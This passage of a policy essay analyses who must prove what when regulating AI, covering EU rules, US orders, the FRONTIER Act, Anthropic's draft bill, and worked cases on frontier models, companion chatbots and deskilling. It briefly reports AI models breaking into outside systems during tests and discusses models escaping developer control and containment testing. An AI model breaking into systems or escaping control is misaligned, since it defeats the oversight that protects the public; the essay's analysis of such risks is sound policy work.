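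Unlike the usual presumption in American federal courts, this one also moves the burden of persuasion, but it only affects how the model is classified. A provider that fails to rebut it must test its model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but can still release the model without prior approval. The burden is on the Commission if it wants to require further safety measures, because its own evaluation must first raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission must also justify any decision to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as how many people use it.

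These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone many of the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027, but they did not change the presumption.

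Even large fines do little if the Commission never learns of an incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that the reporting duty has important limits. LawAI wants regulators to interpret the duty in light of its purpose, so that incidents like OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face do not go unreported.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory shutdown

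Testing is voluntary under President Trump's June 2026 order on early access to new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, so officials who dislike what they find get no new power to stop a release. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework the day after the order, and that two House members released a draft bill the same week.

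Although this order seemed to let companies release a model without proving anything to anyone, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. They returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

The models stayed off the market by default, and Anthropic had to satisfy officials who had published no standard. The department did not have to prove the danger to a judge, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the court review that agency decisions ordinarily receive. LawAI calls this a "de facto licensing regime" and says that whether the decision was wise depends on whose account of the vulnerability's severity one believes.

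### The FRONTIER Act

The two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the central part of their draft on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts more duties on larger companies. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual outside audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending also need an assessment from a government-licensed evaluator. Officials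 may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model could fall outside the law if its developer trained it efficiently enough.

The licensed evaluator has to judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is close to the threshold rule, but it compares total benefits with total risk. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits and an expected $5 billion in catastrophic losses, and a $10 million precaution would halve those losses. The model would pass without the precaution. It would be better if the evaluator also had to judge whether each further precaution is worth its cost.

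To get a licence, evaluators must themselves demonstrate that they are independent of the AI industry. An evaluator loses its licence if a model it has verified falls short, unless it can show that it warned of the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and was ignored. But an injured person can sue an evaluator only for wilful misconduct, and must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

Under the bill, developers don't need approval before release, but the commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill uses California's figures for casualties and damage. It defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to exist now, but the harm could perhaps come later. For example, the secretary could argue that a model which helps people make biological weapons poses a present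 risk even if an attack would take a year to prepare.

In an emergency the secretary can issue a provisional order before making the full finding, and it takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. It then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from that request to hold one and decide. If officials do nothing, the model goes back on sale, because a provisional order lapses after 45 days at most and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding to renew it.

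At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill's definitions do not explain. When federal officials suspend a contractor, the same phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a much lower standard than "more likely than not". The secretary also chooses the hearing officer who must be persuaded. A company can challenge a final order in court, but the judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful or arbitrary. Unless the company has a constitutional claim, no court can review a provisional order while it is in force. A provisional order could easily have covered all 19 days of the June shutdown.

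But the bill would have required the department to give Anthropic its reasons and evidence. Federal officials, including the president, could also have stopped a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill. A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million a day for other violations by developers.

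In discussing federal plans for outside evaluators, the Cato Institute argues that disclosure duties, high compliance costs and evaluators with a reason to be strict could together push developers to block lawful speech. This is a bigger concern for rules on what a chatbot may discuss than for tests of whether it can break into computers, but a test of whether it helps with weapons might involve both what it may say and what it can do.

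### Proposals in the Senate

Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI developers that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company had taken reasonable precautions. SB 1047 also set a standard of reasonable care, but it put the burden on the attorney general to show that the developer had failed to meet it. Because the Senate idea would put the burden on the developer, a company with poor records could lose even if nobody proved that it had been careless. Unless the secretary asked, though, the developer could release its model without proving anything. The proof would also cover the developer's conduct rather than the model's safety, and a company could take every precaution known today and still release something dangerous.

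Opponents blocked a separate bill that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release. Such a waiting period resembles the 60-day one in the 1938 drug law only if officials can object before it ends. If they can only examine the model, they gain evidence but need another law to act on it.

The table also includes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026.

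| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who produces evidence | Who must persuade whom | Standard | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Developer | Attorney general must persuade a court | Lack of reasonable care | Release |
| SB 53 | In force | Developer | Attorney general must persuade a court, but not about safety | More likely than not | Release |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Developer | The state must persuade a court, but not about safety | More likely than not | Release |
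| EU AI Act, classifying a model above the threshold | In force | Provider | Provider must persuade the Commission | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments | Extra duties, but sale continues |
| EU AI Act, requiring further safety measures | Enforceable since August 2026 | Provider and Commission | Commission must justify its demand | "Serious and substantiated concern" | Sale |
| June 2026 order | In effect | Developer, if it volunteers | Nobody | None | Release |
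| Export controls on Anthropic | Ended 1 July | Nobody in public | Anthropic had to persuade officials | None published | Models stay off the market |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | In House committee | Commerce secretary | Secretary must persuade a hearing officer the secretary chose | "Adequate evidence" | Release, and orders lapse |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation | Developer, when asked | Developer must persuade the secretary | Reasonable precautions | Release |
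| 45-day access bill | Blocked | Developer | Nobody, on access alone | None | Release after 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft, blocking a model | Company has promised some changes | Commerce Department | Department must persuade a federal judge | Foreseeable, imminent risk, judged "without deference" | Release |

None of the binding rules in the table currently requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before selling it. That could change after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders want a bill, though the White House may resist one.

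### Anthropic's draft against the FRONTIER Act

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocks these thresholds because 49 deaths and $999 million of damage would apparently be acceptable. The same criticism applies to SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, which use the same figures.

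The two bills differ much more in what happens while people disagree. Suppose an evaluator warns the Commerce Department that a chatbot already on sale may help beginners make a biological weapon, and experts are evenly split on whether it does. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could order the company to withdraw the chatbot the same day. The order might survive the later hearing even if the experts remained split, because a reasonable belief may be enough evidence. A judge who disagreed with a final order would still have to uphold it if the secretary had weighed the evidence and given sensible reasons.

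Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, and the chatbot would stay on sale unless the judge ordered otherwise. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. If the judge found the evidence evenly balanced, the department would lose.

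How much a regulator would have to prove also depends on what counts as a risk. An official who puts the chance of an attack at 10% can be quite certain that a risk exists while being quite unsure that anyone will be hurt. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk and Anthropic's draft requires a foreseeable and imminent one, but neither phrase sets a numerical threshold. On a strict reading, a judge could demand evidence that an attack was likely, as the first panel of judges did in the leaded petrol case. A drafter could prevent this by stating that a small chance of a very large harm is enough.

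Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues for withdrawing the model first and settling the dispute later, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The threshold rule can show when this is right. Suppose a court needs 20 days, a safe model brings $4 billion of benefits a year, and a dangerous model has a 1% chance each day of causing $10 billion of damage. Withdrawing a safe model for 20 days would cost $219 million, while leaving a dangerous one on sale would cost $1.8 billion on average. Withdrawing the model first is therefore better if the chance that it is dangerous is above 11%. If the daily chance of damage were only 0.1%, the threshold would be 53%, and officials could more often wait for the judge. The power to act at once is most useful when harm could come quickly,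 so it makes sense to reserve it for urgent cases.

Hashim collects several other criticisms, including one from Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode. Calvin points out that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public (C in the threshold rule), but not the harm of leaving it on sale (H). Anthropic could answer that no judge would forget the second harm, because the department would already have shown a risk of mass casualties by then. Still, adding a few words to make the comparison explicit would have no downside.

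The draft also has no licences or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors did before the experiment there. This makes the department's burden heavier, because its evidence in court would come largely from an evaluator the developer had picked. The FRONTIER Act's licences would help, but developers could still shop among licensed evaluators. Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

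*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes Anthropic as on the defensive. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He added that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it is needed, and compared the proposal to emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals.

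The comparison is accurate but incomplete. American officials must ask a court to act against an imminent danger in a factory or from a chemical. Mowshowitz replies that a judge can temporarily close a dangerous workplace without first hearing the employer, and that the dangers there are ordinary. Drug law works more like the FRONTIER Act, because the health secretary can suspend a medicine that poses an imminent hazard and hold the hearing afterwards. Officials used that power against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977 and have hardly used it since, so a power to act before a hearing need not lead to constant abuse. But an administration has more political reasons to punish an AI company than the maker of a diabetes drug, and Anthropic had just been through the June shutdown.

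A drafter could combine parts of each bill. The secretary could suspend a model at once, but the order would lapse after perhaps ten days unless a federal judge, deciding afresh, found enough evidence of a serious risk. That would protect the public while the case was argued and prevent the department from judging its own case for 45 days. The judge would need technical advice from someone neither side had chosen.

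Cimino promised to rewrite the draft's language on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Both bills would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53 and RAISE. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino said the new wording would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. He offered only to continue the dialogue on the department's burden of proof.

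Cimino wrote in his reply that the court procedure would not replace export controls, which is hard to reconcile with TechSpot's report that the draft would prevent any other agency from suspending a model. The Commerce Department itself runs the export controls. If it kept them, it could avoid the judge by repeating what it did in June, and the draft's burden of proof would then do little to protect Anthropic.

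## Match the standard to the harm: three worked cases

AI harms differ in how fast they occur, how many people they affect and whether anyone can trace them, so one standard of proof would be too strict for some and too weak for others. American food law tried a single standard in 1958, when the Delaney Clause banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. As Bogen recounts in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the FDA used it to ban artificial sweeteners after tests on rats, and critics objected that the test doses were unrealistic. The procedure below sets the standard separately for each harm.

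1. Describe the harm: who would suffer it, how soon, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether anyone could trace a case to its cause.
2. For each possible measure, estimate the loss from a false alarm (C) and the loss from a missed harm (H). The measure is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above C ÷ (C + H).
3. Ask who can produce the missing evidence most cheaply.
4. Ask what evidence anyone could have by the date of the decision.
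5. Set the burden of production, the burden of persuasion, the standard of proof and the default outcome.
6. Fix a date for review, and name the findings that would bring it forward.

The second step largely determines the standard of proof, and the third usually shows who should produce the evidence. If the fourth shows that nobody could meet the standard in time, the burden of persuasion decides the outcome. The dollar figures and probabilities in the three cases are invented, and an official would have to replace them.

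### A new frontier model

A company has trained a model more capable than any before it. The model might help someone kill thousands of people with a biological weapon, or escape the company's control. Either could happen within days, and nobody could undo it. The company wants its staff to start using the model now, and wants to publish the weights later for anyone to download.

Suppose six months of internal use would be worth $1 billion, and a dangerous model would do an average of $20 billion of damage in that time. The threshold is then about a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, so if officials put the chance at 10%, the staff should not use it. But if the company can contain the model well enough to prevent 90% of the damage, the threshold rises to 33% and internal use makes sense.

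The company should therefore have to prove that its containment works, which is easier than proving that the model is safe. Staff can stage 300 escape attempts, and if the containment stops them all, it probably fails against fewer than one in 100 attempts of that sort. The model may use methods that staff did not test, so the example assumes the containment prevents only nine-tenths of the damage. At a 10% chance of danger, preventing 55% of the damage would be enough, so "more likely than not" leaves a reasonable margin as the standard of proof. The model stays in an isolated test environment until the company persuades the regulator. The permission should lapse after three months or a major update, and any escape, even a harmless one, should suspend it.

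The result depends most on the size of the damage. If an escaped model would do $2 trillion of damage on average, the same containment would still leave $200 billion. The threshold would then fall to 0.5%, and internal use would have to wait.

Publishing the weights needs a separate decision because the company can't contain a model that other people have downloaded. It can offer the model from its own servers instead, so if a false alarm leads it to withhold the weights, users lose only the extra value of downloading, such as privacy and freedom to modify the model. If that extra value is $1 billion, and a dangerous model would do $50 billion more damage if anyone could download it, the threshold is about 2%.

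If officials start at a 10% chance of danger and the company's tests would catch 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%, and the company may publish. If the tests would catch only half, a clean result leaves the chance at about 5%, which is too high to publish. The tests have to catch at least 82% of dangerous models for a clean result to be enough. The company should have to demonstrate that its tests do this, for example by running them on models deliberately made dangerous.

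The developer would carry both burdens for the weights and have to show with 98% confidence that releasing them is safe. Probably nobody could do that today for the most capable models, since METR's reviewers found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate even for a model on the company's own servers. The rule would therefore postpone publication, and the legislator should say that openly. The regulator should review the decision every six months, and sooner if a comparable model becomes available for download. If blocking this model would then prevent only a twentieth of the damage, the threshold for blocking it would rise from a 2% chance that release is unsafe to 29%, and the company could publish.

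Narayanan and Kapoor make a case for less restriction in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that limits on who can have powerful models are hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper and criminals ignore licences. They also argue that such limits make everyone depend on a few models with the same weaknesses, similar to how the dominance of Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s. They would rather strengthen the defences an attacker has to get past, such as controls on dangerous biological materials, which work whether or not the attacker used AI.

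This is a good argument for counting existing defences, which reduce H and so raise the threshold. Defences a government has only planned don't reduce H yet. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI with important work only after it has behaved well in less important work. That became less reassuring in 2026, when models broke into outside systems during tests, before any organisation had trusted them with work.

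They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth, until further measurements settled the question. They use this to argue against costly restrictions. But if research can settle the question, that is also a reason to postpone irreversible decisions.

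People who want more restriction can object that this case is too permissive about internal use. Staff can test containment only against escapes they can imagine, and a model more capable than they are may find another, so the nine-tenths figure is least reliable for the models that matter most. Nobody has a good answer to this objection, and an official who finds it convincing should use a much lower figure. At a minimum, the regulator needs to know that the model exists. The registration duty that Casper and colleagues propose would cover frontier systems whether or not the developer plans to release them.

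### Companion chatbots and minors

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used one. If years of use make a thirteen-year-old worse at friendship, people may not notice until she is an adult, and by then many other things will have affected her too.

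In the best-known trial, a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The team randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or free topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the team adjusted for their starting levels. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The trial also can't show whether having a chatbot is better or worse than having none, because every participant had one.

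In the main trial of *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it act either warm and eager for a relationship or cool and formal, and randomly assigned people to the different versions. People with the warmer versions felt sadder when the conversations ended, by six points on a 100-point scale, and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a cooler one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

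Yet the warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimated difference was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations. That is much stronger evidence than a small study's "no significant difference", although it compares two kinds of chatbot over only a month.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned participants to chat with the companion app Replika or, as a control, play word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among its 183 participants, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

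Zhang and colleagues ran the longest of these studies, surveying 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users at the start tended to remain heavier users, and those people spent less time with others and had slightly lower well-being. The estimated indirect effect was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The team measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so it can't tell which came first. Losing 63% of the participants also makes the result less certain.

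Together these studies suggest that a month of light use does the average adult little harm. They are weak evidence about children who spend hours a day with a chatbot for years.

Suppose that a million minors use companion chatbots and that, if the chatbots are harmful, each year of use does one in 100 of them lasting harm valued at $50,000. A ban would cost each child $200 a year in lost enjoyment and support. Limits on daily time and on features that encourage attachment would cost each child $20 a year and prevent half the harm.

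| Measure | Loss if the chatbots are safe (C) | Loss prevented if they are harmful (H) | Restrict if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban use by minors | $200 million | $500 million | 29% |
| Limit time and features | $20 million | $250 million | 7% |

An official who puts the chance of harm at 15% should require the limits but not the ban. If the chatbots would harm one child in 25 instead of one in 100, the threshold for a ban would fall to 9%, and the official should impose the ban. The limits would not be worth requiring if they cost the average child more than about $44 a year. A cost that high seems unlikely, because Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the cooler versions just as helpful as the warmer ones, and liked them more as the month went on.

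Companies can produce the missing evidence most cheaply, because they have the users and can vary the features. With parents' consent, a company could keep half of a group of existing users on the ordinary version and move the other half to the limited one. The regulator could let the company drop the limits for everyone if the trial showed, with 95% confidence, that the ordinary version lowered well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over a year. The trial would require about 6,400 children in each group. If one child in ten already has well-being low enough to need help, a drop of 0.05 standard deviations would add about nine such children in every 1,000, which is close to the harm assumed above.

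The company would carry both burdens if it wanted to remove the limits, and the regulator would carry the burden of persuasion if it wanted a ban. In the meantime, minors could use the limited version. The regulator should review the rule after two years, or earlier if many more children start wanting the chatbot while liking it less. A one-year trial can't detect a harm that takes ten years to appear, so the company should also pay in advance for researchers to follow the children into adulthood. An independent fund should hold the money, because the company may close before the study ends.

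Some of the danger is immediate, as in the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, and a trial's average result can hide it. A trial of 12,800 children would most likely contain no case of a harm that affects one in 100,000. Developers should therefore also have to show before release that the chatbot responds safely to a child in crisis, which testers can check in days. Checking single conversations isn't enough because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, harm can build up from exchanges that are each harmless.

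Opponents of the limits can reply that the limits hurt the children who most need company. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the lonely. This correlation doesn't show that the chatbots helped, but if they do help, C is larger than the example assumes, and it falls on unhappy children. A company could show whether its chatbot helps lonely children by reporting their trial results separately.

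Supporters of a ban can argue that a million children shouldn't use a product for years before anyone knows what it does to them. Children can't properly consent to the risk, and the benefit looks modest. A legislator who gives harm to a child three times the weight used in the table would have a 12% threshold for a ban, and so should impose one if the chance of harm is 15%. On these numbers, the choice between limits and a ban is close, and it depends as much on that moral weight as on the science.

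### Loss of skill through everyday use

People who let AI do a task may become worse at doing it themselves. The loss may be small for each person, and no single product causes it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

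*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes the study's weaknesses. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed, and it isn't clear that the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients also differed, although one difference makes the result more convincing. The later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have gone up.

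*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the other outcomes fit poorly with a real loss of skill, because neither the average number of adenomas nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly. That is a fair point about advanced adenomas, which hardly changed. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as in the main result, and the study was too small to rule out chance.

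A newer study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but they had also gained up to two years of practice.

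The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. Skill may therefore fade while people rely on AI and return when they stop, which would make the harm much less serious.

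Even if the loss is real, it has to be weighed against what AI adds. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. If AI raises detection by eight points when it is on and lowers it by six when it is off, patients gain overall as long as doctors use it in more than 43% of colonoscopies. The loss matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were incorrect.

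Experiments outside medicine have found short-term losses. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better than other students at maths practice, but worse once the AI was removed. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people had AI for their first 12 problems and then worked without it. They solved fewer of the later problems, and skipped more, than people who had worked alone throughout. More people seem to have dropped out of the group that worked alone, which may exaggerate the gap.

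How people use AI also seems to matter. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that later skill depended more on how much people kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also treats the assistant's design as a way to protect skills. The experiments don't establish a lasting loss of skill, because they measured people soon after they had used AI.

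Suppose ten million pupils use AI for schoolwork. If it weakens their reasoning, they lose an average of $2,000 each in lifetime earnings. If it doesn't, a ban would cost each of them $3,000 in benefits.

| Measure | Loss if AI does not weaken reasoning (C) | Loss prevented if it does (H) | Act if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI for schoolwork | $30 billion | $20 billion | 60% |
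| Allow only tutors that give hints instead of answers | $3 billion | $15 billion | 17% |
| Test pupils without AI for five years | $100 million | $5 billion | 2% |

An official who puts the chance of harm at 30% should pay for the tests and reject the ban. The rule about tutors is also justified at 30%, but only if pupils don't use an ordinary chatbot at home instead. If enough pupils did so to reduce the harm prevented to $3 billion, the rule's threshold would be 50%, above the official's estimate. The government should therefore try the rule in some schools first.

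The tests have to be large. Detecting a loss of half an IQ point would take 14,400 pupils in each group if researchers could assign pupils one by one. In practice they would have to choose at random which schools get AI tools first, and pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information. With m pupils per school, and a share ρ of the variation in scores lying between schools, the sample has to grow by a factor of

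1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so each group needs about 85,000 pupils in 1,700 schools. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores would reduce the number needed.

The government also needs the answer early enough to use it. If reasoning declines by a tenth of a point a year, the loss reaches half a point after five years, when pupils who started at eleven are sixteen. Detecting the decline after two years would take more than half a million pupils in each group, and only a national exam tests that many. The tests also have to start soon, because schools that have not adopted AI will become hard to find. Clair Patterson had the same problem when he studied lead, because no unexposed people were left to compare with.

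Doctors' skills need similar monitoring. Detecting a fall from 30% to 29% in the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp would take about 34,000 colonoscopies in each period. A hospital that does 3,000 a year would need about eleven years for each period, but a national register can pool data from many hospitals. Norway's register supplied the data for the 2026 study. Hospitals could test doctors on recorded procedures, because switching off the AI during real ones might make some patients' examinations worse.

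In this case, the burden of production belongs mainly to school and health authorities, because they already test pupils and keep patient records, and no AI company could measure the effect of all its competitors' products. Companies should have to supply data on how people use their own products. A regulator who wants a ban would have to show that harm is at least 60% likely, and use would continue in the meantime. The government should review the results every two years, and immediately if pupils in schools that adopted AI early fall half a point behind pupils in other schools.

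Sceptics can say that people have always lost skills to better tools and usually gained from the exchange. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a person with AI is often more capable than before, and that research on earlier technologies mostly points against the fear of decline. This argument is convincing for skills that nobody needs any more, but less so for the skills people use to notice the AI's mistakes, so the tests should concentrate on those.

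One objection is that this allocation resembles Kehoe's rule, because use continues until someone proves harm, and a pupil who is eleven now will have left school before the evidence is complete. Unlike Kehoe's rule, however, the law would require someone to look for harm and would specify in advance what finding would count as proof of harm. The experts of 1926 also asked for more research, and it never happened, so the law should set aside money for the tests at the start and require the restrictions to begin automatically if the pupils fall behind.

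### How the procedure fails

Officials can mistake invented numbers for measurements. In the chatbot case, any estimate between 7% and 29% leads to the same rule, so the official doesn't need to defend 15% exactly. If serious estimates ran from 5% to 40%, the calculation would not settle which rule to choose, and an official who published only the middle figure would be hiding a judgment. Publishing the whole range shows people where that judgment was needed. Bogen also quotes a warning from Peter Sandman, an expert on communicating risk, that officials who dismiss public outrage because their calculations look reassuring will end up discrediting the calculations.

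A company that writes its own threshold can choose one it will pass. California's SB 53 already lets developers decide how much catastrophic risk their frameworks tolerate. Suppose the chatbot company could set the tolerable loss of well-being at 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.05. It would need only 400 children in each group instead of 6,400, and the tolerated harm would rise from about nine children in every 1,000 to about 40. Both versions of the rule would require a randomised trial and 95% confidence, so a reader who didn't check the threshold would think them equally strict.

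People can always demand more evidence, because every study leaves some question open. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action on smoking, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay", as Casper and colleagues recount. Regulators can delay a developer the same way by always asking for one more test. Whichever side asks for more evidence should have to say what result would change the decision. If a new study of chatbots could only move the official's estimate to somewhere between 10% and 25%, it would not change the rule, so the decision should not wait for it.

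Companies can also use an approval to protect themselves from later claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a medical device before sale blocks most state-law suits over the device's safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a medicine's warnings even though the FDA had approved the label. The statutes differed, so an AI law should state whether approval blocks lawsuits. It makes little sense for an approval based on a one-year trial to block claims over harm that appears after ten years. The law can at least deny protection to a company that withheld evidence or failed to report what it learned later.

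Finally, a strict rule can push the activity somewhere worse. A developer could move its internal testing to another country, and children could switch to an app that ignores the rules. Many users may not have to switch, because Kirk and colleagues found that people who want company from AI mostly use general-purpose chatbots, which a rule for companion apps would not cover. Suppose the limited version of a chatbot does half as much harm to each child as the ordinary one, and an unregulated app does twice as much. If more than a third of the children moved to the unregulated app, the limits would increase the total harm. The regulator should therefore track both how many children leave and how the rest are doing.
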